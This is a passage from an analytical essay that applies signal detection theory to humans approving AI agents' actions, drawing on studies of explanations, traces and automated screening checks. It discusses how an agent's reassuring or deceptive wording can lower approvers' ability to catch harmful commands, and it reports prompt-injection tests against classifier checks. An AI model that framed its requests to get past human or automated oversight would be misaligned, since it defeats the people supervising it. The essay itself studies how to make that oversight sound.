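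Fatigue seems an unlikely cause, because a run lasted 60 seconds and contained about ten decisions on average, while the classic declines in monitoring tasks develop over many minutes. Time pressure is a more plausible cause, but the game can't confirm it, because the last command always arrives when the least time remains. Unlike the face-matching experiments, the game had no group of players for whom the order was reversed.

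The grouping also produces some of the rise, because of the short freeze after each error. Near the end of a run, a player who answers correctly may have time for one more command, while a player who makes a mistake sits through the freeze until the clock stops. Mistakes are therefore more likely than correct answers to fall on the last command of a run. Suppose every answer takes 5 seconds, a freeze lasts 2, and players miss a third of threats at every point in the game. The next answer then comes 7 seconds after a mistake but 5 seconds after a correct answer, so time is 1.4 times as likely to run out after a mistake. The miss rate among threats that come last would be 41% instead of 33%, even though nobody had become tired or hurried.

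That artefact affects only the final command, so it can't explain a rise that starts several commands earlier. The groups are hard to compare because careful readers and players who kept getting frozen both completed few commands. Wauters removed players who blocked everything but didn't publish the false alarm rate at each point in the run, so the rise could reflect a lower d′, a higher c or more lapses. Hiding the clock from half of the players and counting blocked safe commands at each position would separate most of these explanations with very little change to the game.

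## What does the agent's own wording do?

An approver who is short of time may read an agent's summary of a command and skip the command itself. The summary is easier to follow, but it isn't what the computer will run. Suppose a coding agent wants to run `rm -rf dist/` to clear out old build files. Next to the command, the prompt could contain up to four kinds of wording from the agent:

- a description of the action ("Remove old build files")
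- a reason for it ("so that the new build starts clean")
- an expression of confidence ("this is safe")
- an account of checks already made ("I confirmed that nothing else uses this folder")

The same four sentences could accompany a command that deletes the wrong folder. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a low-level command. The line between action and wording isn't sharp, though, because the agent also chooses file names and writes the comments inside scripts. Even an approver who reads only the command reads some of the agent's wording.

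### The description as a second cue

Suppose the approver forms one impression of danger, x, from the command and another, y, from the description, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, x is higher by d₁ for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and y is higher by d₂. If the random errors in x and y are unrelated, her best strategy is to weight each impression by its own sensitivity and add them:

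total = d₁x + d₂y

The average total is then d₁² + d₂² higher for harmful requests. Its standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²), and dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

With a d₁ of 1.8 and a d₂ of 1.0, the combined d′ is 2.06, a modest gain from a description that is fairly informative by itself.

Even this gain is easy to lose. If the description mostly restates the command, she will tend to misjudge both in the same way, and once the correlation between the two errors reaches 0.56, the description adds nothing. Even if the errors are unrelated, she can trust the description too much. If she gives it more than about 1.6 times the weight she gives the command, she does worse than if she had ignored the description.

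Wording can also reassure an approver without informing them. The table starts from an approver who denies 60% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones, close to the rates in Yan's per-action group.

| Effect of the wording | Harmful denied | Harmless denied | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wording | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Informative on its own (d₂ = 1.0) | 65% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| Makes every request seem less dangerous by 0.5 | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |
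| Makes harmful requests seem less dangerous by 0.8, harmless ones by 0.3 | 29% | 3% | 1.3 | 1.20 |

An agent that ends every request with "this is safe" would produce the result in the third row, unless the approver learned to ignore the phrase. That result could be good or bad, depending on where her threshold was before. It would help an approver who had been denying too many requests.

The last row is the worst case because the wording moves the two curves closer together. An agent could cause this by deliberate deception or by an honest habit. If it justifies unusual steps at greater length than routine ones, and unusual steps are more often harmful, harmful requests will come with more reassurance on average.

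Wording may also change how much of the command she reads. Suppose she would read every command if there were no descriptions, with a d′ of 1.8. With descriptions, her d′ is 2.06 when she reads both and 1.0 when she reads only the description. If she skips half the commands and keeps a neutral threshold, she denies 77% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones, for a d′ of about 1.5. She is then less accurate than she was without descriptions, even though the descriptions are truthful and informative. They help only if she still reads at least about four in five commands.

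### Explanations that raise acceptance

No published experiment seems to vary the wording of real approval prompts while keeping the actions the same. Yan used identical action descriptions in all three groups. Wu and colleagues asked for unnecessary data in a quarter of their permission questions and looked at factors such as demographics, privacy concerns and context, but not phrasing.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge an AI's answers. In these experiments, a wrong answer is the signal and rejecting it is a hit. The important differences from approval are that accepting a wrong answer harms nobody and that wrong answers are usually far more common than harmful requests would be.

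*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an early study, gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were to help them classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answer law school admission questions. Everyone with an assistant saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed (for beer reviews, it was 89% without explanations and 88% with them). A change in c without a change in d′ would produce this pattern, although neither can be calculated exactly from the published averages.

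Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed clear errors early and stopped relying on it. An agent that makes a few obvious mistakes might similarly make its user more wary.

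Some participants used explanations as a substitute for reading. When people who had seen explanations described how they used them, 9% mentioned reading faster and 5% mentioned checking the AI's reasoning.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer. High school graduates each saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one of the following: the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates using the usual formulas.

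| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 46% | 25% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The d′ column doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because people who saw the full reasoning did just as well. The two groups differed in c. The full reasoning made people more willing to accept answers in general, while the two-sided arguments didn't change their threshold. Readers of the full reasoning could have matched the two-sided group by being a little more suspicious.

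Each d′ is based on about 200 judgements and has a standard error of roughly 0.18, so even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could be due to chance. The shifts in c are no more certain. The study provides stronger evidence that none of these texts made people good at judging answers they couldn't check.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

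### Length and expressed confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared what a model's wording conveys about whether its answer is right with what the model's internal confidence could have conveyed. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer.

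The area under the ROC curve was 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the standard explanations and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Multiplying z(area) by √2 converts an area to a d′, which gives 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their errors that the explanations mostly did not convey. These models, from GPT-3.5 to a small version of GPT-4o, are now old, so the size of the gap is a historical result.

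A second set of experiments varied the wording of the explanation. It said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and it was long, short or just a statement of confidence with no reasons. People believed "I am sure" more than "I am not sure", and long explanations more than short ones. But length affected only c, and the long explanations, with median lengths of 64 to 115 words, did not help people recognise errors. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 with long explanations (a d′ of 0.14) and 0.57 with the bare statement (a d′ of 0.25), and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

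Expressed confidence can be more useful when it matches the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where the two matched, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions, because they rarely knew a better answer to substitute. An approver's job is easier in this respect, because she can deny a doubtful request without knowing what the agent should have done instead.

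If an agent's internal confidence had a d′ of about 1.0 and were conveyed perfectly, it would act as the second cue in the worked example and raise d′ from 1.8 to 2.06. Agents may not have such a signal about harm. A model can be rightly confident that a command will work and still be wrong about whether the user would want it.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, separated tone from content. Each of 800 people read one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People flagged 15.5% of the sound pieces, 69% of those with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. The d′ values for the three types of error are about 1.5, 1.4 and 0.75, respectively.

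Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, so they may not all have been careless. Still, the low figure is a bad sign for approval prompts, because a description could be accurate in every word yet leave out an effect of the command. Nothing in such a description would look wrong, so the approver would have to compare it with the command to notice the omission.

Confident wording reduced flagging. People flagged an error in 50% of the pieces of reasoning when the wording was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages seem to combine sound and flawed reasoning, since people flagged about 58% of the flawed pieces. The drop therefore shows that people became less willing to report an error, but not whether d′ also changed. People's agreement with the AI's verdict and their reported trust in it did not differ significantly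 between tones, so a company that surveyed its approvers about trust could miss the effect.

### Deceptive reasons, and sources

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of wording that moves the curves closer together. In the study, 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their ratings. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it.

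On a five-point scale, a wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The reasons therefore narrowed the gap in belief between true and false headlines by about one more point. This points to a lower d′, but calculating the size of the drop would require the spread of the ratings.

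The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This difference may overstate how persuasive deception is, because an honest verdict often confirms what the reader already thinks and so leaves little to change.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Participants who said they knew a topic well believed false headlines slightly more when the AI gave a deceptive reason. But reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing for false headlines. The researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, whereas an agent's ordinary prompts are not filtered this way.

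An approver can usually see the command as well as the agent's description of it, whereas a headline reader has only the explanation. The more the approver relies on the description alone, the more her situation resembles the headline reader's.

An agent's wording seems more useful when it points the reader to independent evidence than when it argues. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers, and that inconsistencies in an explanation could also alert them to unreliable answers. In an approval prompt, the source might be a link to the exact line of the file that a command will run. The link would help only people who open it, and presumably not if it were broken or led to a worthless source.

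### Displays of the agent's steps

Many agents show a trace, a running record of what they have done and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent used a web browser through an interface called Magentic-UI, which displays the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

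In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

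The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the steps in order, a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They recognised 92%, 83% and 100% of correct ones with the same three summaries. With the log-linear rule, these rates give a d′ of about 0.9, 0.9 and 2.1, respectively.

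The evidence for that advantage for the specification is weak. Each display had its own three tasks, only one of which had a correct result, so the tasks could explain the difference. "Insufficient information" also counted as a right answer on some tasks. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A plausible sequence of steps can still contain a badly executed step, and the flowchart hid such errors.

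For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the full trace, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the original display and four with the new one. Half the results were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
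| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a correct result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The better display did not help people catch any more errors. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they raised two fewer false alarms. Under the log-linear rule, those two answers raise d′ from 1.4 to 2.2, which is a good reason not to trust d′ from so few judgements.

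The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, so an organisation could have had low-confidence approvals reviewed again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The estimate is imprecise because each average is based on only 11 wrong acceptances, and the confidence interval for the increase barely excludes zero.

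Green check marks may have contributed, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong. A check mark therefore reported the agent's own checks but looked like independent confirmation. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which an approver with eight seconds can't do. This probably hid some of the difference between the displays.

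Tests of displays also need tasks hard enough to reveal differences. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged an AI's answers correctly 17, 16 and 17 times out of 18 with three different views of its reasoning. These scores are too close to the maximum to show whether one view is better.

### When the reader is another model

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed signal detection study of traces, used five language models as judges instead of humans. The models reviewed restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. In each of 19 tasks, a user listed several requirements, such as low prices, good food and good service. The overseer model saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and one recommendation, which it could accept or reject. Half of the recommendations met every requirement and half violated exactly one. When there was a violation,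 the excerpts always included a review that revealed it.

The recommendation and the reviews stayed the same while the trace varied. The overseer saw no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of each requirement, or a detailed walkthrough with an added claim to have double-checked one of them. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false and concerned the requirement that the restaurant violated. In half of the trials, each review also had a label naming the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgements.

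Without the labels, the pooled results were:

| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The traces made the overseers more suspicious rather than fooling them, and the extra rejections fell on correct work. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, which a reader without the other columns might mistake for a loss of ability.

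The data show that detection didn't get worse, but the steady d′ doesn't establish that sensitivity stayed the same. With each of the two longest traces, the five models together caught all of the roughly 285 errors. The log-linear rule then sets the pooled hit rate at 99.8%, and that correction largely determines d′. If the models had caught 2,850 out of 2,850 with the same false alarm rate, d′ would have been about 3.3 instead of 2.7.

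Without labels, the overseer explained about 60% of its false alarms by saying it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, that reason disappeared and the odds of a false alarm fell by about two-thirds. But false alarms still rose with more detailed traces in three of the five models. In some of these, the overseer treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it. Length alone doesn't explain the rise, since the longest trace produced no more false alarms than the detailed one.

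Without labels, the false alarm rate of a Qwen model rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the longest one, while the rates of two Claude models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The Qwen model was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

The shift toward rejection is the opposite of what earlier experiments found, where people tended to accept more when they saw an explanation. The set-up may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues told the overseers that they were independent quality reviewers and that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and there was no penalty for rejecting. The decisive evidence was also always in front of the overseers, so each extra claim in the trace was one more thing to verify. A person who had to open a file to find the evidence might take the same trace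 as a reason not to open it. No people did these 19 tasks, and an experiment with hidden errors might give a different result even for models.

The harm from the extra suspicion depends heavily on the base rate. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, a detailed trace is worth showing only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, as in the earlier examples of rare harm, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

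## What changes when an automated check screens requests or advises the approver?

When one request in 1,000 is harmful, an approver reads hundreds of harmless requests for each one she should deny. An automated check can screen the requests so that only suspicious ones reach her. It can also advise her, by sending her every request with a warning or recommendation attached.

### Filtering and advising

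A filter raises the base rate among the requests the approver sees, as it did for Yan's model-screened group. It also caps her hit rate, because she can't deny a request that never reaches her. An adviser gives her a second piece of evidence, which she may weigh badly, but it doesn't raise the base rate or cap her hit rate.

Some checks, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, also block risky actions without asking the user. The agent then usually tries a safer route or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic. The approver therefore steps in at an unusual moment, when either the agent keeps attempting something harmful or the check keeps misjudging a harmless job. If the check wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions at random, the chance that it would block any given three in a row would be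 one in a million. But an agent that retries the same step will tend to get the same result, so a run of blocks is weaker evidence of harm than it would be if the errors were independent.

It also matters whether the check and the approver can overrule each other's objections. In Anthropic's trial, blocking every command that either the check or the tester objected to would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, six more than the check alone. Requiring both to object would have stopped 137. That second figure is probably too low for a real system, because a visible warning would have made some testers more careful.

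### The arithmetic of screening

Take 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a check that flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 0.01% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.90/0.01, or 90. The approver now reads 1,089 requests instead of 100,000, but about 11 in 12 of them are still harmless, because harmless requests are so common that even 1% of them greatly outnumber the harmful ones. The check still separates harmful from harmless requests well, since its rates correspond to a d′ of 3.6.

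The higher base rate among flagged requests lowers the approver's best threshold. With a d′ of 1.8 and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula derived earlier gives a threshold of 1.28 for unscreened requests and −1.22 for flagged ones, so she should deny a flagged request unless it looks fairly safe. The table assumes that her impressions are unrelated to the check's errors and that requests without a flag run automatically.

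| Arrangement | Harmful stopped | Harmless stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, ideal approver | 35 | 1,470 | 7,900 |
| Check blocks everything it flags | 90 | 999 | 2,000 |
| Approver decides on flagged requests, c still 1.28 | 32 | 15 | 6,850 |
| Approver decides on flagged requests, c moved to −1.22 | 88 | 625 | 1,780 |

If the approver doesn't change her threshold when a check is added, slightly fewer harmful requests are stopped than if she worked alone, because a request is now stopped only if both the check and the approver flag it. An organisation that adds a check but leaves its approvers' thresholds unchanged could lose most of the check's benefit.

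Only about one in 9,900 unflagged requests is harmful. By the same calculation, reading them all would reduce losses by about 20 units, but the approver's time, at eight seconds a request, is worth about 1,300. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, reading them would reduce losses by about 2,100 units, which is more than her time is worth. So a filter suits moderate stakes, and an adviser that leaves every request for her to read makes more sense when a single miss would be a disaster.

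### Why flagged requests may be harder to judge

As in Yan's study, the harmless requests that still reach the approver after screening tend to be ones that look alarming, such as deletions. They may alarm her for the same reason the check flagged them.

Suppose the check's score and the approver's impression have a correlation of 0.3, both among harmful requests and among harmless ones. (The overlap between testers' and auto mode's catches in Anthropic's trial implies about 0.28 for dangerous commands, but this estimate is rough because there were only six commands that testers caught and auto mode missed.) The 1% of harmless requests that get flagged have scores averaging 2.67 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so to the approver they look 0.3 × 2.67, or 0.80, standard deviations more dangerous than the average harmless request. The flagged harmful requests are 90% of all harmful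 ones, so they look only 0.06 more dangerous than the harmful average. Among flagged requests, the distance between the harmful and harmless curves therefore shrinks from 1.8 to 1.06. The curves are also slightly narrower, which makes her d′ about 1.1.

So the approver's d′ falls even though she is as skilled as before and the base rate has risen from 0.1% to 8.3%. At a d′ of 1.1, her review saves only about 25 units compared with blocking everything the check flags, and reading the requests costs about 14 units. With a correlation of 0.5, her d′ would be about 0.6 and her review would save almost nothing. With a correlation of about 0.73, the two curves would have the same average.

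A check that also blocks the most blatant requests makes the approver's job harder, because the harmful requests that still reach her are the subtle ones. Her review is most useful when she has evidence the check lacks, such as knowing that a colleague asked for a deletion this morning.

### A check and a person in series

Flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms combined automatic monitors with human review long before AI agents existed. The monitor raises an alarm, and a person then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the two as detectors in series whose evidence is noisy and partly correlated. Designers usually chose the alarm threshold that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one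 for the monitor and person together, and that their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the person's way of monitoring. They recommended considering the person's workload when setting the threshold.

An invented example shows why. The check still has a d′ of 3.6, but its threshold can be set at three levels. It flags 70% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones at the highest threshold, 90% and 1% at the middle one, and 99% and 10% at the lowest. The approver catches 90% of the harmful requests she reads and approves whatever she has no time to read. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests the check and the approver stop together.

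| Requests she can read | Strict check (170 flags) | Middle setting (1,089 flags) | Lenient check (10,089 flags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63 | 15 | 2 |
| 1,100 | 63 | 81 | 10 |
| 11,000 | 63 | 81 | 89 |

Here, a "strict" check flags a request only when the evidence is strong. The best setting differs between workloads, even though the abilities of the check and the approver stay the same. Real approvers don't have such a sharp limit, but a long list of flags causes them another problem. About 41% of the requests flagged by the strict check are harmful, compared with 1% of those flagged by the lenient check. With the lenient check, approvers therefore face the same problems of rare harm that a filter should reduce.

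Choosing a threshold this way requires both of the check's error rates, and published tests often give only one. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Extra information should raise d′, but Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether the classifier also blocked more harmless actions, so part of the gain could come from a lower threshold.

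Another test in the same announcement is weak evidence that auto mode's check helps. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check, so there was almost nothing for the check to stop. With OpenAI's Codex, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with its Auto-review check. That comparison is better evidence of what a check can add, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

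### Responding to warnings and relying on silence

In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning system, which is acting on its warnings, from reliance on it, which is assuming that all is well when it gives no warning. An approver with an advisory check complies by denying flagged requests and relies on the check by approving the others without much inspection.

In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found roughly this in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew simulated drones, searched for targets and watched for system failures with an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures. Misses were associated with worse performance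 on the other tasks, presumably because participants were busy watching the gauges.

The separation was less clear in a stronger test. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment in which 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. Two of the aids were right in 60% of trials but made opposite kinds of error.

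| Aid | Failures announced | False alerts | Participants' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 |

People with the aid that raised false alarms did significantly worse than people with no aid, and they accepted 35% of its false alerts. The miss-prone aid lowered performance less, and its difference from no aid was not statistically significant. Participants caught about 95% of the failures it missed, but they also reported failures in 18% of the trials where it correctly gave no alert.

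False alarms also made people rely less on the aid. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so people had no need to check the gauge when it was silent. Yet even before any alert sounded, people with this aid steered worse than people with the perfect aid, which suggests they were checking the gauge anyway. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, similarly found that false alarms drew pilots' eyes toward the raw data and away from their other tasks.

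Douer and Meyer found an even larger error in how people rely on an aid. Thirty students sorted rectangles into long ("defective") and short ("intact") with an aid that showed a red or a green light. The lengths overlapped so much that the students' own d′ was 1. One of the aids had a d′ of 2.3 but a very low threshold, so it showed red for 99.6% of defective items and 65% of intact ones. After a red light, the students' average threshold was −0.1, close to the ideal of −0.4. After a green light, which was right 99% of the time, their average threshold was 0.6 when the ideal was 4.6, so they kept rejecting items that were almost certainly intact. They had little chance to learn this, because a block of 50 items contained only about ten green lights. An approver whose check flags one request in 100 would see a much higher proportion of unflagged requests, and might quickly come to trust the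 absence of a flag.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

People who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes a proposal that after enough false alarms, an operator's first thought on hearing another is that it is false too. It also cites a report that people regularly disable warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process industries. Many Claude Code users have similarly switched off permission prompts.

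In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, however, participants answered 93% of the true alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid, even though 32 of its 72 alerts were false, compared with 96% for the perfect aid. They could check each alert against the gauge, and a failure occurred in half of all trials. The study had about eight people in each group, too few to detect a small drop in the response rate.

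Neither finding transfers directly to a check whose flags are 92% false. An approver who learns this and approves more flagged requests may be applying the threshold formula correctly. With a d′ of 1.8 and equally bad errors, the ideal threshold for flagged requests is 1.34, at which she would approve about two-thirds of the harmful ones. A drop in compliance is worrying when it goes beyond what the share of true warnings and the severity of each kind of error justify.

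### How far aided judges fall short

If the check advises on every request, the approver can combine its evidence with her own. Ideally, she weights each by its sensitivity, as with a command and its description. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how close people come to that ideal in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*.

In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images made of orange and blue dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. They worked alone for 100 trials and with an automated aid for another 100. The instructions told them the aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3, and after each answer they learned whether they were right. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54 on average. Bartlett and McCarley compared the result with seven strategies:

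| Strategy | How much higher d′ would have been |
|---|---|
| Weight each source of evidence by its sensitivity | 1.00 |
| Weight both sources equally | 0.92 |
| Shift the threshold by the ideal amount after each verdict | 0.69 |
| Say "orange" if either says "orange" | 0.46 |
| Let the better judge decide every time | 0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

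People would therefore have done better, on average, to rely on whichever judgement was more accurate, their own or the aid's, and it was usually the aid's. They lost more accuracy by combining the two poorly than their own observations added.

Two strategies explained the answers about equally well. In the first, people shift their threshold to favor the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should. The fitted thresholds were −0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", against ideals of −1.19 and 1.19. In the second, people follow the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they are. The second explanation works only if that share varies evenly from 0 to 100% across people, so Bartlett and McCarley tentatively prefer the first. The first also resembles the "sluggish beta" seen when base rates change. A study of approvers could tell the two apart by leaving some blatantly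 harmful requests unflagged. Someone who shifts her threshold too little would still catch these more often than subtle ones, while someone using the second strategy would be equally likely to defer to the check on both.

In the screening example, an approver who moved their criterion only halfway from 1.28 to −1.22 would let through 17 of the 90 flagged harmful requests. The total loss would be about 2,900 units, compared with 2,000 if the organisation blocked everything the check flagged. This estimate extrapolates from a task with orange and blue dots, in which the two answers were correct equally often, to harm that is much rarer.

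Better displays and incentives did not close the gap. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, but this helped people no more than the verdict alone. Points for correct answers made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley later tested other formats in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* and found that the format did not affect how much people depended on the aid. Practice may not help much either. In *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms* (1997), people adjusted to a warning system within the first 100 trials and then moved toward the ideal slowly or not at all.

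*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found the shortfall. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people used an aid close to chance almost optimally but a highly reliable one very inefficiently. Improving a check may therefore improve the final decision less than the check's d′ would suggest, unless the organisation also changes how much influence the approver has over that decision.

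### How much does the approver contribute?

If an approver nearly always follows the check, it is doubtful how much of the decision is hers. Douer and Meyer measure this with entropy, H, the average uncertainty in an outcome. If X is the person's action and Y is the check's verdict, her responsibility is

H(X|Y)/H(X)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about her action that remains once the verdict is known. The ratio is 1 if the verdict tells us nothing about what she will do, and 0 if it settles the matter. Suppose a check flags half of all requests. An approver who follows its verdict 90% of the time, whether or not there is a flag, has a responsibility of 47%. At 99% it is 8%.

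In their first experiment, 60 students sorted rectangles with aids of different quality. Students with a d′ of 1 who had an aid with a d′ of 2.3 ideally would have had a responsibility of 12%, but they took on 46%. Together, student and aid had a d′ of 2.0, so these students too would have done better to copy the aid.

People seemed to know roughly how much they were contributing. Across the six combinations of person and aid in the two experiments, average self-ratings of contribution correlated at 0.94 with measured responsibility. But this correlation is based on only six averages, and averages can hide large errors by individuals. The ratings also depended more on how good people thought the aid was than on what they had done with it, so an approver who wrongly thinks a check is poor might overestimate her own contribution.

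The measure shows how independent a person's decisions are of the check, which is different from how useful they are. Someone who approves and denies at random has a responsibility of 100%. In the screening example, responsibility for whether a request runs is 17% for the approver with the ideal threshold and 48% for the one who kept her old threshold and let 58 of the 90 flagged harmful requests through. A rule requiring high human responsibility would favour the worse approver. In the paper that introduced the measure, Douer and Meyer caution that it assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of what the person and the machine can do.

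### When the approver sees the answer first

An approver might investigate for herself in case the check is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well that works when people have already seen an AI's answer. They chose two-option questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). The AI answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

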